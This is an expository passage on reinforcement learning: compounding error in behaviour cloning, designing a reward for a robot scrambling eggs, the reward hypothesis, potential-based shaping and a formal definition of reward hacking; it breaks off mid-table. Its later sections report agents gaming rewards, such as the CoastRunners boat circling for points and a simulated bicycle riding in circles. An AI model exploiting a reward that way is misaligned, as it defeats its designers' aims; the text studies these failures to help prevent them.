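The definition of a mistake has to change for torques and angles. A policy can choose exactly the same Go move as an expert, but its torque will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1, and the bound T²ε for a walk of 100 time steps is 10,000, although the total loss can't exceed 100. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the guarantees from Ross and Bagnell and from Foster and colleagues both depend on this kind of exact matching.

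A better measure is the size of the error, which depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies earlier errors. Suppose a policy gets a robot's lean wrong by 0.01 degrees at every time step. If each step shrinks the existing error to 0.9 of its size, the total never exceeds 0.1 degrees. If errors simply add up, the total after 100 steps is 1 degree. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.05, the total after 100 steps is 26 degrees.

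Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can magnify errors even in a system where disturbances die out quickly, both under the teacher's control and with no control at all. They assume that the teacher's policy is smooth and always gives the same action in the same state. The learner sees only demonstrations, doesn't know how the system responds to commands and can't try anything out. Its policy must be smooth, use only the current state and, if it is random, add the same kind of noise in every state. For some systems of this kind, the policy's error when it runs for T time steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 131 for 100 time steps and about 17,000 for 200.

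A simplified example from the paper shows why. Let x be the robot's deviation from the right path and u its correction:

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ

Here ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. If ρ = 1.1, the correction u = −1.1x removes the deviation at once when ξ is +1, but multiplies it by −2.2 when ξ is −1. A deviation of 0.001 then grows to more than 2 in ten time steps. Any correction proportional to x makes the deviation grow by at least a factor of 1.1 per time step in one of the two cases. The learner can't tell from demonstrations which case holds if the teacher never leaves the path, because x is then always zero.

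Unlike the systems in the main theorem, this example is unstable when left alone. In those systems, doing nothing would be safe but would not match the teacher's actions in the demonstrated states. In simulations of such a system, the cloned policy's error when controlling the system rose during training while its validation loss fell, and random commands did better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and many systems behave better. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous, and the clone's loss relative to the teacher didn't grow with the length of the walk. But the teacher had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, so somebody had to write a reward before any labels existed.

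*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies another way to narrow the gap, which is to round continuous actions to a finite list so that exact matches become possible. But rounding introduces an error, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result implies that this error can also grow exponentially.

### Changing the policy or the demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two common practices in robotics avoid exponential growth in error under different conditions. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes once, predicts a series of commands and carries out several of them before observing again. If disturbances fade by themselves, they do so while the chunk runs, and the policy has fewer chances to magnify them with bad corrections.

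Robot arms often meet this condition. Many policies for them output a target position for the hand, and a fast PD controller tracks it, so the effect of a small push dies away. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives the strongest guarantees against failure for soft, heavily damped controller settings and the weakest for stiff, lightly damped ones. Seo also shows that the setting with the lowest validation loss is not necessarily the safest.

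Errors are more serious in a walking robot, because its controller can hold every joint at its target while the body falls over. For systems that need constant correction, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error. In their worst case, error grows as 2ᵀ over T time steps, which is a factor of more than 1,000 after ten steps.

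For such systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's commands during the demonstration. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the teacher's next command shows how to bring it back. The teacher still performs the task and doesn't have to label a video of the learner's mistakes. In their simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger, but the teachers were programs. A human teacher would have to control a walking robot well enough to keep it upright despite the noise.

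### What robots learn from demonstrations

Despite these limits, imitation has produced many of the recent advances in robot manipulation. The usual method is *teleoperation*, in which a person drives the robot with a controller while the system records the commands. Because the labels are the robot's own commands, no one has to translate human movements into robot actions. The person also sees the effect of each command and can correct mistakes, so the recordings include recoveries from small errors.

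Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 predicts chunks of actions. They studied why this helps, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each. They found that a demonstrator's command was easier to predict from the camera image ten time steps earlier than from the current one. People take time to react, so a recording pairs each command with an image that came too late to influence it, and even a skilled operator's labels are slightly wrong for the states they are attached to.

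A chunked policy partly corrects for this, since most of its commands are based on an older image. Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy choosing one action at a time from a delayed image did at least as well as chunking on these tasks. In other settings, the delay alone was not enough. Chunking also helped there because it trains the network to predict from many different delays, and combining these predictions makes the policy more robust.

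These methods reduce the damage from imperfect labels but still need a person who can do the task by controlling the robot. The 90 tasks took 4,500 successful demonstrations. Collecting that many is feasible for an arm on a fixed base, because the operator can steer the hand and leave the joints to the controller. An operator steering every joint of a walking robot would again have to supply the 60,000 numbers a minute.

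### Motion capture as a signal of style

Researchers can train a policy to walk using recordings of human movement without action labels. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a method from computer graphics, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's movement. The policy receives a *style reward* when its movement looks like the recordings. Reinforcement learning finds the motor commands by trial and error, so the recordings don't need to include them.

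*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) applies AMP to a humanoid, with 127 retargeted clips of people walking. The discriminator examines two successive poses and outputs a score D, which training pushes towards 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the policy's. The rewards are:

style reward = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

total reward = 0.9 × task reward + 0.1 × style reward

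A movement receives a style reward of 1 if the discriminator classifies it as human, 0.75 if the discriminator's output is uncertain (D = 0), and 0 if the discriminator confidently classifies it as the policy's. Many different gaits can score well, so the policy doesn't have to match a particular footstep at a particular moment.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, learned a style reward from only a few seconds of a German Shepherd's movement. It replaced a complicated hand-written reward for natural movement. The resulting policy worked on a real four-legged robot, which used little energy and changed gait naturally.

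The recordings also limit what the robot learns. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of five gaits on a physical humanoid. The style reward made training faster and tracking more accurate for walking-type gaits, but it restricted the range of movement in running and jumping, so the researchers left it out for those gaits. Another practical drawback, according to *FMP* (2026), is that the discriminator learns alongside the policy, so every new policy needs a new discriminator and access to all the recordings. Some newer methods, including FMP, instead train a generative model of the movements once and reuse it.

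The style reward also doesn't specify where the robot should go or how fast. For the humanoid trained on 127 clips, the designers still had to write a task reward, which carries 90% of the weight.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the whole reward from demonstrations. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour earns at least as much as any alternative, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every behaviour equally good, and doubling any reward that fits gives another that fits. Rewards that agree on the demonstrations but differ elsewhere cause more trouble. If a person always walks straight to a door with a lamp above it, a reward for reaching the door and a reward for reaching the lamp fit equally well,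 but they favour different behaviour if someone moves the lamp. Algorithms therefore need an extra rule to choose among the rewards that fit, such as preferring the one that most clearly separates the demonstrations from other behaviour. Inferring a reward also doesn't by itself prevent compounding error, since Simchowitz and colleagues' result covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't try out its policy.

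Practice can greatly improve on direct imitation, even when the reward comes from only part of each demonstration. A Stanford University lecture describes an experiment with 50 demonstrations of a robot task, in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the final states of the demonstrations and used its output as a reward. After starting from the same demonstrations and practising with this reward, the robot succeeded 62% of the time.

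## Writing a reward for scrambling an egg

Christiano and colleagues warn that a simple reward for a task like scrambling an egg will often lead a robot to maximise the reward without satisfying anyone. Suppose a designer writes the reward for a robot arm at a stove. The robot starts with raw egg in a cold pan. It can pick up a fork or a whisk, turn the hob up and down, and serve the egg by tipping it onto a plate. The attempt ends when the robot serves the egg or after ten minutes.

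### From outcomes to numbers

The designer first lists the outcomes that matter. The person eating the egg cares about its texture, doneness and flavour, the kitchen's owner also cares about spills and time, and nobody wants the robot to burn someone or start a fire. In *Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot*, Saito, Hiramoto and colleagues (2023) trained a humanoid to scramble eggs and judged the results by three rules: no piece larger than 15 cm, nothing burnt and nothing raw. A person can check these rules quickly, but they leave out flavour, speed and safety.

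The robot then needs a sensor to measure each outcome. A camera above the pan shows colour and lumps, but only on the upper side of the egg and only when the arm isn't in the way. Saito and colleagues' robot sometimes blocked its own view, so it also used touch and torque sensors. A scale can detect spilled egg and a clock can measure time, but a typical robot has no sensor for creaminess.

The readings also have to become numbers. Suppose the designer's software estimates four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

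- D, the share of the egg that has set
- L, the share that is in lumps wider than 3 cm
- B, the share that has turned brown
- W, the share that has landed outside the pan and the plate

Even these simple measures involve arbitrary choices. A lump of 2.9 cm doesn't count at all, while one of 3.1 cm counts in full. Someone also has to decide which shade of egg counts as brown.

### A formula and its repairs

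The designer still has to choose the weights and decide when the robot receives its reward. Suppose the designer worries most about burning, then about lumps, and wants the robot to get feedback every second:

reward per second = D + 2(1 − L) + 3(1 − B) − 10W

A careful cook might take three minutes, with the egg setting steadily and never browning or forming a large lump. This earns an average of 5.5 points a second, or 990 in total. A robot that leaves the hob off and stirs raw egg until time runs out earns 5 points a second, or 3,000 in total. Raw egg has no lumps or brown patches, and the robot would stop earning points if it served the egg. Discounting each second by 1% narrows the gap, but stirring raw egg still earns 499 points, against 448 for careful cooking. A robot could earn even more by cooking the egg gently and then keeping it in the pan for the other seven minutes, but it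 would probably discover stirring raw egg first.

The designer can repair this by giving the reward only once, at the end, and charging for time. With T as the number of minutes taken, and no credit for an egg that never reaches the plate:

score on serving = 100D − 50L − 200B − 300W − 5T

Stirring cold egg for ten minutes now scores −50. A soft egg that is 95% set, with 10% in large lumps and 1% browned, after three minutes scores 95 − 5 − 2 − 15 = 73.

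But a dry, rubbery egg can score higher. If the robot cooks the egg for another minute, until all of it has set, and chops it so that only 5% is in large lumps, the score rises to 75.5. The score always increases as more of the egg sets, so the designer replaces 100D with 100 − 200|D − 0.9|, which is highest when 90% of the egg has set. The soft egg now scores 68 and the rubbery one 55.5.

This repair relies on a camera that sees only the top of the egg. A robot can turn up the heat, cut the egg into small pieces and serve it after 90 seconds without turning the pieces over. The underside is burnt, but the camera detects no browning and measures the top as 90% set. With 10% of the egg in large lumps, the score is 100 − 5 − 7.5 = 87.5, well above the soft egg's. The designer could add a camera that inspects the underside before serving, but too much salt, a piece of shell or a child's hand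 near the hob would still not affect the score.

### What holding a whisk should earn

Pardo asks what reward a robot should get for picking up a fork rather than a whisk, and for holding it at 45 rather than 90 degrees. The formula above gives no reward for any of these choices. This follows a principle stated in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023): "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

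A whisk may still be more useful than a fork, but that difference belongs in the value of each state. If the robot's current policy averages 68 points after picking up a whisk and 60 after picking up a fork, those averages are the values of the two states. The fork state could have the higher value for a robot whose gripper slips on whisk handles. The best angle for the whisk also changes during the task, because scraping the bottom of the pan and beating the egg need different movements. If the reward included a fixed bonus for holding the whisk at 45 degrees, a robot could collect it over the sink.

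Rewarding only the outcome, however, gives the agent little feedback. An arm with seven joints that receives 50 sets of commands a second uses 63,000 numbers to cook for three minutes, and gets one number back as a reward. It would need to cook many eggs to learn which of those commands helped. A designer might therefore decide to reward using the whisk after all, but such intermediate rewards create their own loopholes.

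Accidents are just as hard to score. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on "dropping a clean fork". If there is another fork in the drawer, the robot loses a few seconds. If it was the last one, the robot may have to stop and wash it. The right penalty depends on what happens next, which is again a matter of value.

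### Unknown criteria, missing sensors and disputed weights

A designer may be unable to say what makes an egg good, may have no way to measure it, or may not know how much it matters compared with everything else. These problems need different remedies. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure whose steps roughly correspond to them. The designer first lists the aims of the task, asking why each one matters until only fundamental aims remain. The designer then finds measurable quantities that represent those aims, and finally sets the weights by asking people to choose between outcomes.

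Saito and colleagues' taste test suggests that their three rules missed something important. Twelve people ranked three dishes: one made by a person, one by the robot using its learned policy, and one by the robot replaying the recorded movements from a demonstration. A dish earned three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| Dish | Appearance | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a person | 29 | 27 |
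| Robot, learned policy | 28 | 21 |
| Robot, replayed movements | 15 | 24 |

Replaying the movements left some egg raw and some burnt, yet the tasters liked the result about as much as the egg cooked by the learned policy. Saito and colleagues attribute this to some people preferring firmer eggs. The test was small, but it suggests that better cameras wouldn't have been enough to specify a reward, because nobody had written down what the tasters were looking for.

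Saltiness is a clear criterion, but it is difficult to measure. In *Mastication-Enhanced Taste-Based Classification of Multi-Ingredient Dishes for Robotic Cooking*, Sochacki, Abdulali and Iida (2022) gave a robot a probe that measures how well food conducts electricity, which depends partly on its salt content. They cooked nine versions of scrambled egg with different amounts of salt and tomato, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Using the average reading from a blended sample, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 means no mistakes. Dishes with different ingredients can have the same average. When the robot measured many points on the plate both before and after blending, the score rose to 0.93, because tomatoes release juice when crushed, which changes the readings.

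The score might be lower on a newly cooked batch of eggs, since the training and test examples for each version came from the same plate of food. The researchers let every dish cool to room temperature because heat changes the readings. A reward that used this probe in a hot pan would have to correct for the heat.

Robots can also exploit flaws in measurements, as the burnt underside showed. Shi and Knox suggest measuring the same aim in several different ways, so that the easiest way to satisfy every measure is to do roughly what the designer wants. To detect burning, the designer might combine the camera with a smoke detector and a thermometer in the pan.

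Even with perfect measurements, the designer would have to defend the weights. The formula above subtracts 5 points for each minute, the same as for browning 2.5% of the egg. Few people who wrote down 200 and 5 would have had that trade-off in mind. An egg that is ready in three minutes with 4% browned scores 2 points higher than an otherwise identical egg that takes five minutes and has no browning. If someone would rather wait for the second egg, the weight on browning must be more than 50 times the weight on a minute, but in the formula it is only 40 times. Shi and Knox choose comparisons like this so that each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights. The method needs relatively few questions, but it assumes that the designer has already found the right quantities and that adding them up makes sense.

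Knox and colleagues describe similar but larger difficulties in writing rewards for self-driving cars. The quality of a drive depends on progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, comfort and pollution, and the designer has to measure all of these and combine them into one number. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators weigh them differently, and the right balance may differ between regions. Much of a drive's worth depends on whether the car reaches its destination, so designers are tempted to add rewards along the way.

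There is also no accepted test for whether one driving reward is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research that measures how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. Designers usually use trial and error, judging a reward by the behaviour it produces. Trial and error is faster with eggs, which take only a few minutes to cook and taste, but a household whose members disagree about runny eggs would also have no agreed way to decide which reward is better.

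### What is proved about the reward hypothesis

According to the reward hypothesis, accumulated reward can express any goal. If this were false for scrambling an egg, there would be no point in looking for a better formula. Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They described tasks as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

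A breakfast for two has the same structure. Suppose the robot cooks two eggs in turn and should make one soft and one firm, in either order. Let s₁ and f₁ be the rewards for making the first egg soft or firm, and s₂ and f₂ the rewards for the second, after any discounting. Both acceptable breakfasts should earn the same best return, V:

s₁ + f₂ = f₁ + s₂ = V

Adding the two sums and rearranging gives:

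(s₁ + s₂) + (f₁ + f₂) = 2V

If two soft eggs earn less than V, two firm eggs must earn more than V, so the reward can't rank both mixed breakfasts above both unmixed ones. It can if the state records how the first egg turned out, because a firm second egg can then earn more after a soft first egg than after a firm one. Whether a suitable reward exists can therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

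Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They start from the designer's preferences between trajectories, which they call histories, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
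- Transitivity: someone who prefers soft eggs to firm ones, and firm ones to burnt ones, also prefers soft eggs to burnt ones.
- Independence: someone who prefers a soft egg to a firm one also prefers a coin toss between a soft egg and toast to a coin toss between a firm egg and toast.
- Continuity: if a dull egg ranks between a perfect egg and a kitchen fire, some gamble between the perfect egg and the fire is exactly as good as the dull egg.
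- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event.

When these conditions hold, each event t has a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t), and the worth u of a history that starts with t and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The breakfast for two violates the last condition. If the first egg is soft, a firm second egg is preferable, and vice versa. Multiplying the strength of a preference by a factor from 0 to 1 can weaken it but can't reverse it.

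Reasonable people may reject other conditions too. Continuity fails for a designer who wouldn't accept any chance of a fire, however small, in exchange for a better egg. In practice, anyone who switches on a hob accepts a small chance of fire. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping another above a fixed limit can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomparable options or values with no common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions that determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task with several objectives, a risk-sensitive task, or a "modal" task, which concerns what could happen as well as what does.

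### Why existence doesn't provide a formula

Most of what people want from a scrambled egg probably meets the five conditions, at least roughly. If so, a suitable reward exists, and both papers give efficient algorithms for constructing one. But the algorithms need information the designer doesn't have.

Abel and colleagues' method starts from a list of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or trajectories, and a full model of how the environment responds to actions. A designer who could list the acceptable policies for scrambling an egg could simply install one of them. The designer would also have to know which kitchen the robot will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

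Bowling and colleagues' method starts from a complete set of preferences, including preferences between gambles, and produces a function that assigns a number to every pair of observation and action. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible values, so nobody could fill in this function one entry at a time. In practice, a designer needs a short formula or a network that generalises from examples, and the method provides neither.

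The reward may also depend on things the robot can't observe. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does and supplies the reward. For an egg, the designer could be a person who tastes it. The theorem can therefore guarantee that a reward exists as a function of the taster's experience, but not that it could be computed from a camera and a scale.

### What served as the reward in real cooking robots

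In the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concludes that no universal method for specifying rewards exists and that designers have to choose tools to suit each application. Builders of cooking robots have mostly avoided writing a complete reward formula.

Saito and colleagues trained their humanoid on 32 teleoperated demonstrations, without a reward, and used the three rules only to judge the finished eggs. The robot met all three in 36 of 40 trials with familiar ingredients and 47 of 60 with new ones. It learned to stir the whole pan while the egg was raw and to flip and split pieces as they set, though nobody had programmed this change.

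*Closed-Loop Robotic Cooking of Scrambled Eggs with a Salinity-based 'Taste' Sensor* comes closer to a formula. The robot uses salinity readings to estimate how salty and how well mixed the egg is, then adjusts its cooking to meet the user's specifications. This works for the two qualities the sensor can estimate.

In *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Junge, Hughes and colleagues used people's ratings to improve a robot's omelettes. The robot had five adjustable settings: the amounts of salt and pepper, the whisking time, the number of stirs in the pan and the cooking time. People scored each omelette's flavour, appearance and texture from 0 to 10. The program fitted a statistical model to predict the scores from the settings, then used it to choose better settings. The study took 73 omelettes, even though choosing five numbers for a robot whose movements are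 already programmed is much simpler than learning to move an arm.

The researchers compared two ways of collecting the scores. In the sequential method, each score helped determine the next omelette, and tasters couldn't change their scores. In the batch method, the robot made ten omelettes with widely varying settings, and tasters could revise their scores. Being able to revise helped because people judge an omelette against the ones they have already eaten and the ones they expect next. Junge and colleagues report larger improvements with the batch method. But their measure of improvement multiplies the gain in score by the variance of the settings, which was about twice as high in the batch trials, so the comparison partly reflects the trial design.

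Tasters can also eat only so much at a time, and their memory of earlier omelettes fades, so the researchers couldn't collect more scores by continuing on other days. Fumiya Iida, who led the research, says in New Atlas' *Robot chef uses machine learning to perfect its omelette-making skills* that people "can never be totally objective when it comes to food".

More recent systems often reward only success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught a robot to flip an object in a pan, among other tasks. They trained a classifier to recognise success and gave the robot a positive reward when it completed the task and zero otherwise. Demonstrations and human corrections helped the robot find its first successes. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, depending on the task, and the policies succeeded on average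 about twice as often as policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the researchers converted the labels into this reward:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
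- −1 at every other step

The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so faster successes score higher. C has to be large, or the robot could score higher by failing quickly. An espresso attempt can last 200 seconds. If each of the robot's 50 commands a second counts as a step, a success just before the deadline scores about −10,000. With C = 1,000, a robot that dropped the coffee after one second would score far higher, at about −1,050.

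To turn a single judgment of a whole attempt into labels for individual actions, the researchers train a second network to predict the return from the current observation, then use its predictions to judge shorter stretches of the attempt. Suppose it predicts that 40 steps remain and, ten steps later, that 25 remain. The robot has saved five steps compared with the original prediction, so its *advantage* is +5. The researchers label each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. They train the policy on both kinds and prompt it for positive actions when it runs.

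People supply some action labels too. An operator can take over to correct a mistake, and the researchers label every correction as positive, although they acknowledge that even experts don't correct consistently. On the espresso task, the method more than doubled successful drinks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this approach to humanoid robots in shops, again treating human corrections as positive regardless of their estimated advantage.

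The success label can include whatever a person can check. In one laundry test, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar faced up, a rule meant to stop the robot from folding shirts face down. An espresso counted as a success if the robot completed every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The criterion didn't include taste, so a bitter espresso could get the same reward as a good one.

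## Rewarding partial progress, and the loopholes it opens

Without demonstrations or human corrections to start it off, an agent may never earn a reward for success, so designers often reward partial progress too. This can make learning much faster but can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### How rarely chance succeeds

A reward is *sparse* if the agent receives it only on success, and *dense* if the agent receives it at most steps. Suppose that scrambling an egg takes six stages: gripping the whisk, lighting the hob, stirring, turning down the heat, lifting the pan and tipping the egg onto a plate. If a robot moving at random completes each stage one time in 20, it completes all six one time in 64 million (20⁶). At ten minutes an attempt, the first success would take about 1,200 years on average. If the robot instead earns a reward for each stage and keeps every skill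 it learns, it needs about 20 attempts per stage, or 120 in all, which take 20 hours.

Long computer games pose the same problem. To win NetHack, a dungeon game, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues note that agents win too rarely to learn from a reward given only for winning. Go also has a sparse reward, but it avoids this problem because when a program plays against itself, one side wins even if both move at random.

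A dense reward doesn't necessarily help. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends a reward of −1 per step, the same as the espresso robot's, for an agent that should reach a goal as quickly as possible. But if each attempt ends after 200 steps, an agent that has never reached the goal earns −200 every time, whatever it does. To guide the agent, the reward has to be higher for better failed attempts than for worse ones.

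Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. Sparse rewards are simple to write, but designers use them less often, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). In NetHack, researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of heading for the amulet.

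### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot starts 20 steps from a door and earns 10 for reaching it. To speed up learning, the designer adds +1 for every step towards the door and leaves steps away from it at zero. Each attempt ends at the door or after 200 steps. The second column of this table gives the total reward for three plans, without discounting:

| Plan | Steps back cost nothing | Steps back cost 1 |
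|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the door | 30 | 30 |
| Pace to and fro for 200 steps | 100 | 0 |
| Pace for 180 steps, then walk to the door | 120 | 30 |

When the robot paces, half of its steps take it towards the door, so pacing earns 100, ten times the reward for reaching the door. The robot earns the most reward by pacing as long as possible and reaching the door on the last step.

A larger reward for the door doesn't remove the incentive to pace. If the door is worth 1,000, walking straight there earns 1,020, but pacing first earns 1,110. Heavy discounting removes the incentive in this example, because with γ = 0.9, walking straight to the door earns 10.1 and pacing earns about 5.3. But at the same discount, a reward of 10 for a door 100 steps away would be worth only 0.0003 at the start.

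Knox considers another repair, which gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other action. Pacing now loses reward. But the designer has to know the right action in every position, as with action labels, and the reward becomes wrong if the goal moves.

The last column of the table shows a simpler fix, which subtracts 1 from the reward for each step back. Each step back then cancels the reward for a step forward, so the robot is rewarded only for net progress.

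### Two agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

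A reward for staying upright could cause a similar problem. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, and the agent can collect enough reward by balancing, it may earn more by never turning.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, on the assumption that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

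OpenAI's researchers didn't add a shaping reward, because the game's own score already rewarded partial progress. Hitting targets indicates progress only if the boat hits each one once. Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the course had been laid out differently. A designer therefore can't rule out such a loop from the reward function alone, and also has to consider which rewarded actions an agent can repeat in its environment.

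### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a general way to add rewards without creating loops. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. The agent then receives this extra reward when it moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁:

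shaping reward = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task does end, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way:

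shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy has no effect on where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this holds for comparisons between trajectories with the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, the shaping can reverse the ranking.

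The repair that penalized steps back is nearly an example of this. With Φ equal to minus the distance to the door and γ = 1, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1. But a robot that paces until time runs out finishes 20 steps from the door, where the potential is −20 instead of zero. To meet the condition exactly, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the time limit, which adds 20 to this robot's reward on its last step. Pacing would then earn 20 and walking straight to the door 30, the same difference of 10 as under the original reward. Leaving out the final reward is harmless here, but Knox warns that designers often overlook the theorem's assumptions.

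Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, except for rescaling the original reward. A designer who adds a different kind of bonus therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure the bonus is safe.

### What makes a potential useful

The theorem does not establish whether a potential makes learning faster. The most useful potential is the value function of the best policy. In the first section's example, with γ = 0.9, positions one, two and three steps from the door had values of 10, 9 and 8.1. If the designer uses these values as the potential, a step forward from three steps away earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. A step back, to a position with a value of 7.29, earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. In every position, the best action earns 0 in total and any worse action earns less on average. The robot no longer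 has to work out the long-term effects of its actions, because the next reward already reflects them.

A designer seldom knows these values, so the potential is usually a guess, such as one based on the straight-line distance to the goal. If a table stands between the robot and the door, the robot has to move away from the door to get round it, and this potential penalises that move. Going round the table is still the best policy, but a robot that has never reached the door may learn to stay in front of the table.

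Many algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that follows. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Adding the shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent a first guess at the values, which saves time if the guess is good but otherwise has to be unlearned.

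The evidence on how much learning time potential-based shaping saves is mixed. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials based on distance or subgoals could substantially reduce learning time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that they sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, although they were much less sensitive to their scaling than ordinary shaping rewards were.

Ordinary shaping remains common, and the harm it does can be hard to see. Knox and colleagues warn that added rewards may help an agent learn faster while worsening the best behaviour it can reach. The pacing robot's training curve would rise towards 120 while its average time to reach the door also rose. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each, so that designers can see when the two diverge.

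### When a proxy can be hacked

The circling bicycle and boat are cases of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is possible. They compare a *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants, with the *proxy* used in training. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

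J(π, true) < J(π′, true) and J(π, proxy) > J(π′, proxy)

The definition means that a change of policy can increase the expected return from the proxy while reducing the expected return from the true reward. It doesn't require the agent to find the best policy under the proxy, since training often stops well short of that.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a fixed reward for each room, and the designer may leave out a room or treat unequal rooms as equal:

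| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
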